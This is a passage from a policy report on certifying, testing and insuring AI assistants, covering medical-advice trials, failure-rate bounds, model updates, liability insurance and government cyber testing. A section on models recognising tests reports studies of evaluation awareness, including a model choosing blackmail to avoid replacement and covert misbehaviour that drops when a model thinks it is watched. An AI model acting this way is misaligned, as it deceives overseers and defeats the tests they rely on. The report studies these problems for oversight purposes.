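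A single mark on a general-purpose assistant could report its average quality, but that average can be high even if the assistant does badly on rare and dangerous subjects. Suppose 90% of conversations are about homework, 8% about tax and 2% about medicine, and the assistant answers well 99%, 95% and 80% of the time, respectively. Its average is 98.3%, although it gets one medicine question in five wrong.

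The certifier could instead require a pass in every subject, but then it needs a list of subjects, and broad headings aren't specific enough. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that following AI advice would move people closer to the saving and spending that standard economic models recommend. The same research found that AI did poorly at adjusting spending after a loss of income and let investment portfolios drift instead of rebalancing them. A mark for "financial advice" would cover both the strengths and the weaknesses, and the mother would learn nothing about tax deductions from the research.

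Pasfield (2025), in *Powering LLM Regulation through Data*, proposes certifying AI products one use at a time, starting with the uses that matter most to society, and concedes that nobody could certify every possible use. This is sensible, but the assistant will still answer questions about uses the certifier left out. Product law usually defines a product's use by the purpose its maker intended. The developer of a general-purpose assistant had no reason to specify such a purpose, so the certifier has to define the use instead.

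### When the patient does the typing

Even for a well-defined use such as triage, a test can measure the wrong thing. The best evidence is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial run in Britain in the autumn of 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a reader should consider.

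The researchers then asked 1,298 members of the public to imagine they had the symptoms. Some used one of three AI models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
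|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models were no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the user's first message left out something important in 16 of them. The user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models' replies still included a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but they listed 2.21 possibilities on average, most of them wrong, and users were bad at picking the right one. Wording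 also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

A certifier relying on medical exam questions or simulated patients could have missed all this. The models did well on exam questions about the same conditions, in some cases scoring above 80% where people using them scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by AI models, scored higher than real people, and their results on naming conditions were unrelated to which scenarios real people found hard.

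The trial's volunteers were not ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or might panic. All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for what the user left out. A certifier would need to check that directly. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) criticizes the usual method of feeding a model a fixed script, because the script reveals the decisive facts whether or not the model asks for them. For two of its cases, vomiting and calf pain, the study therefore added a simulated patient that answered only what the model asked.

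### Newer trials

More recent studies have encouraging results about design but don't repeat Bean's comparison. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two versions of an agent built to prepare people for a doctor's appointment. The study was offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health app. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive, and the agents' users more often said they felt prepared. The two kinds of chatbot were similarly safe. Structuring the conversation therefore seems to help, but every group used AI, and feeling prepared doesn't mean that someone will choose the right care.

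In another study, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients at one hospital while physicians watched every chat. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a chat on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Someone using a chatbot alone has no such supervision. The study also had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

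A Chinese trial registered as *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* is closer to what a certifier needs. It has 6,360 participants answer a medical question unaided, then answer it again with either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. The registry entry describes the design but gives no results.

It also matters whether people follow an assistant's advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Among those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice, but their well-being did not improve. Bean's participants often ignored correct suggestions. The results may differ because Bean's participants were dealing with invented illnesses instead of their own problems, or because Luettgau and colleagues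 relied on what people said they had done. A certifier can't assume that users will act on every answer or that they will ignore the bad ones.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model can also behave differently when it is being tested, even if nobody programmed it to.

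In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Recognising a test is a problem if it changes how a model behaves. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in an invented company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and told it to consider whether the situation was real. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test.

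That is only a correlation, since something else in the model's reasoning could have caused both the conclusion and the blackmail. Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They altered OpenAI models' written reasoning and found that awareness of being tested reduced covert misbehaviour and that removing this awareness increased it.

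These experiments used extreme scenarios and models from 2025, and none measured medical advice. An assistant might be no more careful with a test patient than with a real one. But tidy, exam-style case histories are easy to recognise as tests, so a certifier should at least check whether its results change when the same symptoms are described in a rambling message full of typos.

Format affects scores even if models don't recognise the test. In the first experiment of *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five models chose the right urgency in 63.6% of cases under a rigid answer format and 70.1% in natural wording. The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show which change mattered. Two honest certifiers could still publish different scores for the same assistant just because they asked their questions differently.

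### What 5,000 clean conversations prove

Suppose a certifier solves those problems, tests an assistant in 5,000 realistic conversations and finds no bad answers. If the true rate of bad answers is p, the chance of finding none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, known as the 95% upper bound, is the p at which that chance falls to 5%:

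(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 5,000 conversations, the bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06%.

If the assistant has 120 million advice conversations a week, a failure rate of 0.06% would mean 72,000 bad answers a week. The test can't rule out that many, though there may be none. To bring the bound down to 100 bad answers a week, the certifier would need 3.6 million test conversations without a failure.

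The bad answers might also be concentrated where they do the most harm. If one conversation in a hundred is an emergency, the sample contains only about 50 emergencies, and the upper bound on the rate of bad answers among them is about 6%. All 72,000 bad answers could be missed emergencies. A certifier can fix this by testing 5,000 emergencies instead of 5,000 ordinary conversations, which is another reason to define the use first.

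It is generous to assume a clean result. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 112 written cases each. The chatbots underestimated the urgency of 5.5% of emergencies, or 6.7% if the answers the researchers couldn't classify count as errors. Either figure is around a hundred times the 0.06% bound. In the Google hospital study, where nobody had to stop a chat, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 3%, because the study had only 98 patients.

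Even these bounds hold only if the test conversations are independent and a random sample of the real ones. If the certifier tests only in English, 5,000 clean conversations provide no bound for people who write in Vietnamese. The finding at the start of this report, that ChatGPT Health underestimated more than half of emergencies, came from trials that were not independent. According to *Evaluation format*, the figure comes from 33 errors in 64 trials, which were 16 variations on each of four cases covering only two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis. The trials are good evidence of a problem with those conditions but weak evidence about emergencies in general.

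Finally, the graders have to notice the bad answers. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 0.12%, or 144,000 bad answers a week. The formula accounts for bad luck in drawing the sample, but not for a test that leaves out the hard cases or graders who miss bad answers.

### The product changes after the test

Drengenberg could check that a clock radio in a Sears store matched the one he had tested, but an AI assistant may be a different product by the time the certifier publishes its report. A developer can replace a model overnight, while Bean and colleagues needed almost eight weeks to collect their data.

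Versions of the same model can differ widely. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) collected 855 answers about mental health from each of 27 models. Claude Opus 4.6 advised consulting a professional in 67.4% of its answers, and the later Opus 4.8 did so in 85.7%. The rate fell from 90.4% for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to 80.7% for 3.7 Flash. An older version, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reminded users that it was not a doctor in 19.3% of its answers, compared with 0.4% for 3.7 Flash. These figures measure caution rather than accuracy, but a certificate that relied on such warnings would have gone out of date.

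A certifier can't assume that updates are improvements. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each, and found no overall improvement in newer models. The most accurate was o1-mini, at 78%. The certifier also can't save money by testing a new model on old conversations. *SymptomAI* (2026) did this with 2,737 conversations that Gemini 2.0 Flash had held with users. The researchers could compare the diagnoses that later models drew from the transcripts, but they couldn't find out what those models would have asked the users.

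The model is only one part of the product. Developers put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation, and can change it without changing the model. Assistants also search the web and remember earlier conversations. An assistant that remembers a user's panic attacks might be quicker to explain chest pain as anxiety, and a certifier testing from a new account would miss this. Many researchers test a simpler setup. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* used models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and its basic condition had no system prompt or tools. This is a reasonable way to study a model, but it doesn't test the app that people use.

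Connecticut's IVOs must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change. The Connecticut General Assembly's list of examples isn't exhaustive, so a new system prompt could count. A change of intended use is on the list but is harder to identify. If a developer adds a health section to its assistant and invites people to upload medical records, it has clearly changed the intended use. If a pharmacy chain closes and millions of people start asking the same assistant about their prescriptions, the risk may grow just as much, but nothing triggers a reassessment because the developer has changed nothing.

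### How far people stretch a seal

Even if a certifier carefully words an assistant's mark for medicine doses, a mother who asks the assistant a tax question may still find the logo reassuring.

Experiments on food labels suggest that people infer more from a label than it covers. An organic label describes how farmers grew the ingredients, not how many calories the food contains. Yet in *The "Organic" Path to Obesity?*, Jonathon Schuldt and Norbert Schwarz (2010) found that students judged Oreo cookies made with organic ingredients to be lower in calories than ordinary ones. In a second experiment, students were more forgiving of a dieter who skipped exercise if she had chosen an organic dessert.

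People can also misread the basic meaning of a familiar sign. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 52% of American internet users thought that a company with a privacy policy must keep all the information it collects about them confidential, when the policy may in fact allow the company to share it. TRUSTe's privacy seal probably misled people in a similar way.

Neither the cookie experiments nor the survey concerned AI, and a user might be more careful about a child's medicine than about a cookie. But the mistake is easier to make with a general-purpose assistant. A toaster's mark appears on a product with one use, whereas an assistant answers questions inside and outside its certified uses in the same window and the same confident tone.

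A developer could display the mark only beside answers that fall within its scope, but it would need software to identify those answers, and the software would make mistakes. For example, a request for the cheapest turmeric capsules for a mother on warfarin, a blood thinner, looks like a shopping question, but the important part of a good answer is the warning that turmeric may increase her risk of bleeding. The certifier would have to test the software as well as the advice.

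### Five ways to repair the seal

Certifiers could narrow what the mark says, or change how they collect the evidence. The examples below are invented, and all concern medicine doses.

| Repair | What the mark could say |
|---|---|
| Certify the firm | This developer tests dosing advice before every release and investigates complaints |
| Certify one domain | This assistant passed a test of dosing questions |
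| Certify one deployment | This pharmacy's app, with its current model and instructions, passed a test with the pharmacy's customers |
| Publish a measured claim with an expiry date | Version 4 gave unsafe doses in 7 of 10,000 test conversations; valid until 1 March or the next version |
| Monitor live use | Reviewers found unsafe doses in 9 of 20,000 real conversations sampled in November |

Certifying the firm avoids the need to list uses, and the certificate survives an update. But it provides the least information about any particular answer, as with ISO/IEC 42001. In 2017 the FDA began a pilot of a similar approach with nine companies, including Apple, Roche and Fitbit, to test whether a company with a good record of developing software could get its products to market after a lighter review. The agency ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that such a system would need a change in the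 law. A developer without good procedures will miss its own mistakes, but the father with the feverish toddler needs to know more than whether the developer has them.

He would learn more from a certificate for one domain. Under Pasfield's plan, experts write questions for a particular use, agree on good answers and set a pass mark. They publish some examples so that developers know what to expect, but keep the real test secret and refresh it to keep the questions out of models' training data. Experts grade the first submissions by hand, and software later does some of the grading. One assistant could hold several certificates, for instance as a mental health coach and a diet coach. The plan leaves open how often an assistant would have to be retested and which updates would require it. It also relies on written questions with agreed answers, the kind of test that failed to predict how Bean's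 participants would fare.

Certifying one deployment is the solution that best fits traditional certification. A pharmacy knows roughly who uses its app and what for, and it can keep the instructions constant and ask the developer for a dated version of the model that doesn't change. UL Solutions already ties its UL 3115 certificates to one version and one use. The pharmacy can also try the app on its own customers before the launch. But people will still ask the assistant they already have on their phones, and certifying the pharmacy's app doesn't help them. The pharmacy will also have to get the app certified again when the developer retires the old model.

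A seal that expires is less misleading than one that stays valid after the product has changed. A claim based on measurement should give the number of conversations as well as the number of failures, so that readers can see that no failures in 100 conversations is weaker evidence of a low failure rate than seven in 10,000. It should also say whether real people took part. Trials with people are slower than automated tests but not always prohibitively expensive. Bean and colleagues paid each of their 1,298 participants £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, excluding the cost of the doctors, the software and the researchers' time. A developer that updates its assistant every month could run the automated test each time and repeat the human trial once or twice a year. Journalists, hospitals and competitors would read the numbers, even if few users did.

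Monitoring live use is the only remedy that addresses all the changes at once, including changes in what people ask. Real conversations are by definition representative, and there is no test for a model to detect. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* shows that this is feasible on a large scale. It covers all 116,890 consultations completed on Symptomate, a public symptom checker, over 28 weeks in 2025. The logs recorded symptoms, the advice on urgency and what users said they intended to do next.

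Conversation logs could not record whether an assistant's advice was right. Reviewers can spot advice that was dangerous given what the user wrote, but to find cases where the user left something out, they would have to contact people afterwards or link conversations to hospital records. Both need consent, and people tell assistants things they would not want a certifier to read. Monitoring also finds a fault only after it has reached users, and the developer controls the logs.

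For a general-purpose assistant, the most defensible seal would be a measured claim about one domain, with an expiry date, supported by checks on a random sample of live conversations. It might cover dosing advice and triage but not tax or homework, and a developer might find it less attractive than a logo that seems to cover everything. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* draws similarly modest conclusions. It found that GPT-5.5 was the best of three models at answering questions about lung and breathing problems, that all three made major safety errors, and that the results apply only to the prompts, settings, interfaces and period tested.

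### Would agency approval do better?

A government regulator would face the same problems as a private certifier. If the FDA reviewed 5,000 conversations and found no failures, its upper bound on the failure rate would still be 0.06%, and simulated patients would mislead its reviewers just as easily. The FDA usually deals with the problem of use by approving a device for a stated purpose, but a general-purpose assistant doesn't have one.

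The agency does have a better answer to the problem of updates. Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without asking for permission each time. In guidance for AI devices from December 2024, the FDA asks for three things:

1. a description of each planned change;
2. a protocol for making it, including the data, the tests and the results the new version must achieve;
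3. an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the changes affect one another.

The maker of software that reads heart scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner and promise to release the new version only if it misses no more disease than the old one. The EU AI Act has a similar rule, under which changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning don't require a new assessment if the provider described them in the first one.

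These plans work best when the manufacturer can say in advance what will change. The FDA expects the changes to be specific and testable, and to keep the device within its intended use. Replacing the model behind a general-purpose assistant may change the assistant's answers on every subject, in ways the developer can't predict. The developer could still promise to repeat a fixed set of safety tests before each release. Private certifiers could use similar plans, and Connecticut's agreements with IVOs could use them to specify which updates count as material.

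Agencies have an advantage in monitoring. Manufacturers of medical devices must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and the agency can inspect their complaint files. A private certifier gets such reports only if its contract requires them. But the reporting duty doesn't apply to an assistant that the FDA does not treat as a device.

Many people also think official approval means more than it does. In a study of 2,944 American adults, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin (2011) found that 39% believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects. When choosing between two cholesterol drugs, 71% of people given a short explanation picked the one known to prevent heart attacks, compared with 59% of those given no explanation. An AI seal or an agency's approval could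 carry a similar explanation, such as "tested on medicine doses only", and the certifier could run a trial to check whether reading it makes users more careful with the AI's tax advice.

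## Who would pay for a seal against harm to strangers?

A short explanation beside a seal can help only the people who read it. If someone uses an AI assistant to plan an attack on a hospital's computers and the hospital has to cancel operations, the patients affected didn't choose the assistant and may never find out which one the attacker used.

People pay for a safe toaster because a bad one could burn down their own kitchen. A parent has a similar reason to prefer an assistant that gets medicine doses right. Attackers want an assistant that doesn't refuse, so a seal for careful refusals would put them off, and a public list of certified assistants would show them which ones to avoid.

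Honest customers have little reason to pay for this kind of safety either. Strict safeguards sometimes block legitimate work, such as a security team testing its employer's network. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $20 million a year and prevent $200 million in losses to strangers. If customers would pay only $2 million more for it, the developer would leave it out if it considered only sales.

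Attackers can also switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones. It has since measured a smaller gap, but warns that open-weight models may not match the most recent jumps in hacking ability.

The fire insurers behind UL could demand safe wiring because their customers owned the buildings. A hospital's insurer also loses money when an attacker shuts the hospital down, but it can't influence which assistant the attacker uses, so protecting strangers requires pressure on the assistant's developer.

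### Weil's case for compulsory insurance

Weil would apply that pressure through liability insurance. He expects verifiers that developers choose and pay to become lenient, and he doesn't expect customers to correct them when the victims are strangers. His alternative puts an insurer in the verifier's place:

1. The government sets a minimum amount of liability cover that developers must carry, and checks that insurers can pay their claims.
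2. An insurer assesses the developer, using its own specialists or an independent evaluator.
3. The insurer sets a premium. If the premium is too low, the insurer loses money on claims, and if it is too high, the developer goes to a rival.
4. The insurer keeps monitoring the developer and can insist on fixes as a condition of cover. A major change, such as a new frontier training run, triggers a fresh assessment.
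5. Victims can still sue the developer, which gets no immunity, and the insurer pays up to the policy's limit.

This raises L, the cost of a false pass, in the formula for a certifier's honesty. The insurer pays for the harm that results from a careless assessment even if nobody exposes the carelessness.

Compulsory cover would also deal with harms larger than a developer could pay for. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $100 million. It would lose money by spending $300 million a year on a precaution that removed the risk. If the law made it carry $50 billion of cover, the premium would have to be at least $500 million a year, and the precaution would pay for itself. The requirement works only if the insurer can tell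 whether the developer has taken the precaution.

Critics doubt that insurers can price a risk with so little history. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of losses. With AI, they could start with a cautious price and charge more for models that are hard to evaluate, which would reward developers for being open.

More seriously, a liability insurer pays only what the developer legally owes. After a cyberattack, the developer would argue that the criminal caused the damage, and the victim might be unable to prove which assistant helped. If such claims usually fail, the insurer has little reason to look closely at the developer. Weil's plan therefore needs liability rules that strangers can use, such as those the CLAIM Act is meant to create.

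### Boilers and reactors

Weil's precedents include insurance for steam boilers, which used to explode often. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in Connecticut in 1866, sold insurance together with regular inspections, so it helped prevent accidents as well as paying for them. States later made inspections compulsory, and many let insurers' inspectors do them. But a boiler explosion also wrecked the owner's factory, so the owner had a reason to want the inspection, whereas an AI developer might lose nothing directly when a criminal misuses its model.

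Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because a reactor accident could harm people many miles away. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to carry insurance, and insurers formed pools to provide it even though no commercial reactor had melted down. Each site now needs $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, operators across the country owe up to about $166 million for each of their reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion.

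Price-Anderson shows that insurers can cover a new and frightening technology, but it supports only part of Weil's plan. The act caps the industry's liability, whereas Weil wants developers to remain fully liable. The insurers also never replaced the public regulator, which licenses reactors and can shut them down.

### Losses too big to insure

Weil accepts that no private insurer could cover the largest catastrophes. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, about a thousand times the nuclear insurance pool. An insurer that would go bankrupt in such a disaster has no more reason to worry about it than a paid auditor does, so the premium won't reflect the risk.

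For these extreme risks, he would keep public oversight, make insurers disclose their assessments, and hold them liable for false ones. He would also let courts award punitive damages for near misses. Many precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring, would plausibly make catastrophes less likely too, but an insurer has no financial reason to demand a precaution that helps only in a disaster beyond its policy limit.

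Anthropic warned in its share-listing filing that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI-related incident (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Even an ordinary legal loss can exceed a developer's cover. The same filing shows that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

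Several proposals would spread large losses more widely. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, combines compulsory private insurance with an industry pool for recurring losses and federal backing for extreme ones. Under shared residual liability, which Weil also favours, every frontier developer would help pay for a catastrophe that any of them caused. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would give developers a reason to monitor one another and slow their race. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens.

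In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual insurer that frontier developers would own. It would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Its owners would understand the technology better than most insurers, and each would lose money if another were careless. But they might also agree to enforce the standards leniently on one another or set terms that kept out newcomers. Trout, Kvist and Dattani work for AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, and AIUC would benefit from a larger AI insurance market.

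### What insurers cover now

ElevenLabs was the first company to get insurance based on an AIUC-1 certificate. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* describes a policy that covers the actions of voice agents the company's customers use. ElevenLabs gives the example of an agent telling a customer something wrong, as Air Canada's chatbot did.

The policy is evidence that insurers will use test results to decide what to cover, but only weak evidence that they would cover harm to strangers from a cyberattack. ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't name the insurers, the premium or the maximum payout, so outsiders can't tell how much money the insurers are risking on the certificate.

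Other insurers are moving in the opposite direction. Ordinary business policies used to cover many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (unrelated to the ISO behind ISO/IEC 42001), which drafts standard American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.

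*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that insurers are nervous because one faulty system can produce thousands of identical claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. It expects to pay an average of $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, $20 million would cover the claims in about 998 years out of 1,000. If all the companies use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average yearly payout is the same, but the insurer needs 50 times as much money in reserve.

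By August 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) had counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. That number doesn't show what share of businesses have lost cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to build a stronger American market for AI insurance.

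Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers now cover AI explicitly. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, sees specialist insurers and start-ups moving into the gaps left by insurers that have pulled back. But if Congress made cover compulsory and nobody would sell enough of it, the requirement would become a ban on frontier development. Weil accepts that a developer may have to slow down if its premium is too high. That is reasonable when the price reflects the danger, but insurers may also refuse cover because they don't understand the risk.

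A developer could get around the requirement by buying cover from an insurer it owns. The law would have to forbid this, because the developer would again be assessing itself with its own money.

### Did cyber insurance improve security?

Cyber insurance is an obvious test of whether insurers make clients safer, and the evidence is not very encouraging. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance*, a 2020 study based on interviews with people in the industry, found that insurers typically gathered little information between selling a policy and renewing it about 12 months later. Clients had to report only changes above a certain threshold, so their risks could grow without the insurer noticing. An AI developer may release several models between renewals.

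Theoretical models give mixed predictions about whether insurance improves security. *Cyber Insurance for Cyber Resilience* (2023) cites several in which insurance makes connected systems less secure overall, even though each customer is better off. An insured company has less to fear from a break-in, so it may spend less on preventing one, and attackers can then use its computers against others. *On the Role of Risk Perceptions in Cyber Insurance Contracts* (2022) derives conditions under which insurance leads customers to invest more in protection. One condition is that the insurer is better than the customer at estimating the harm, but a frontier AI developer will usually know more than its insurer.

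Insurers can learn from losses. After ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many began to require basic protections such as two-step logins. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* recommends that insurers set similar conditions for covering AI risks instead of excluding them. This approach suits frequent, moderate losses, because insurers get many chances to correct their mistakes, but they would learn too late from a rare attack that kills thousands of people.

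This evidence doesn't refute Weil, since cyber insurance is mostly voluntary and much of it covers the customer's own losses. He also says insurance improves safety only if the customer still bears part of the cost and the insurer has enough capital. But the cyber market shows that insurers with money at stake don't always monitor closely.

### How supporters of licensed verifiers can reply

Weil says supporters of IVOs answer the charge of leniency by citing UL's record and the government's power to revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Weil underrates how early revocation can work. An official can act against a verifier after one badly run test, before anyone is hurt, whereas an insurer that underestimates a risk may collect premiums for years. A verifier's duties can also cover harms that courts would never compensate. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that found an imminent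 catastrophic risk would have had to tell the government. An insurer with the same information might just cancel the policy, unless the law required it to report.

The two sides could combine their plans. Weil suggests amending the FRONTIER Act to connect its verifiers to insurance, and his insurers could hire the same evaluators that would otherwise become IVOs. The evaluator would then work for a company that loses money if the assessment is wrong, while the government kept the power to remove the evaluator. For harms that insurers can afford to cover, this would be better than either plan alone. For larger harms, oversight would have to rely mostly on the evaluator's licence and the government's own tests.

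### What a government can test

A recent British test is an example of public testing. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no way in left on purpose. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI worked with SpecterOps, a private security firm, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every run they completed.

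| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve attempts is a small sample, but twelve successes would be unlikely if the true success rate in this setting were below about 78%. In April, Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish AISI's easier network test, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

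The test conditions favored the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured what an attacker might achieve if the safeguards failed, not what the public version would do. A certifier would need to test the safeguards separately, and a developer has little commercial reason to pay for either test.

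A government can add three things to private testing:

- **Classified knowledge.** Intelligence agencies know about attacks and weapons that private evaluators can't study. This probably matters more for biological and chemical weapons than for cyberattacks, since a private firm helped to build Zero Energy.
- **Compulsory access.** AISI relies on developers' cooperation and has no legal power to demand a model. The European Commission can demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them under the AI Act.
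- **The power to stop a release.** AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and OpenAI launched it later that month, before AISI published its results. AISI could not have blocked the launch. The July FRONTIER Act would have let the US Secretary of Commerce do so in an emergency.

Developers disagree about that last power. The Institute for Security and Technology compares two proposals. Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, federal evaluators could recommend changes but not block a model, while an Anthropic proposal would let the government block or reverse a release. OpenAI's plan would also let a developer go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through without finished evaluations just when it had the most work.

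### Staff, secrets and politics

The Institute for Security and Technology estimates that a draft of the Great American AI Act implied about $100 million a year for the US government's AI evaluators. It expects specialists' salaries and secure computers to strain that budget more than running tests would. Faster hiring rules would not close the pay gap with AI companies. The agency would also have to recruit from those companies, so it would need rules to keep new staff out of decisions about their former employers. Classified knowledge is also hard to use, because the evaluators need security clearances and a way to receive other agencies' secrets.

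Public testers make mistakes too. Zero Energy had a setup error, and AISI has published an incident report on an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of its cyber tests. In October 2026 AISI described how it had improved the security of its testing and what work remained. AISI had also expected Zero Energy to challenge models for much longer than it did, so a government can't rely on one difficult test for years.

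Political independence is harder to secure than better computers. AISI is a research organisation inside a government department that also promotes Britain's AI industry. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Elected governments are entitled to set priorities, but they could also press a tester to spare a company whose investment they want.

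Legislators could protect the testers by giving their director a fixed term and requiring them to publish their results. Publication would work for a score on a simulated network, but it would be much less useful for a test involving weapons, because the government has to keep secret the details that outsiders would need to check the verdict.
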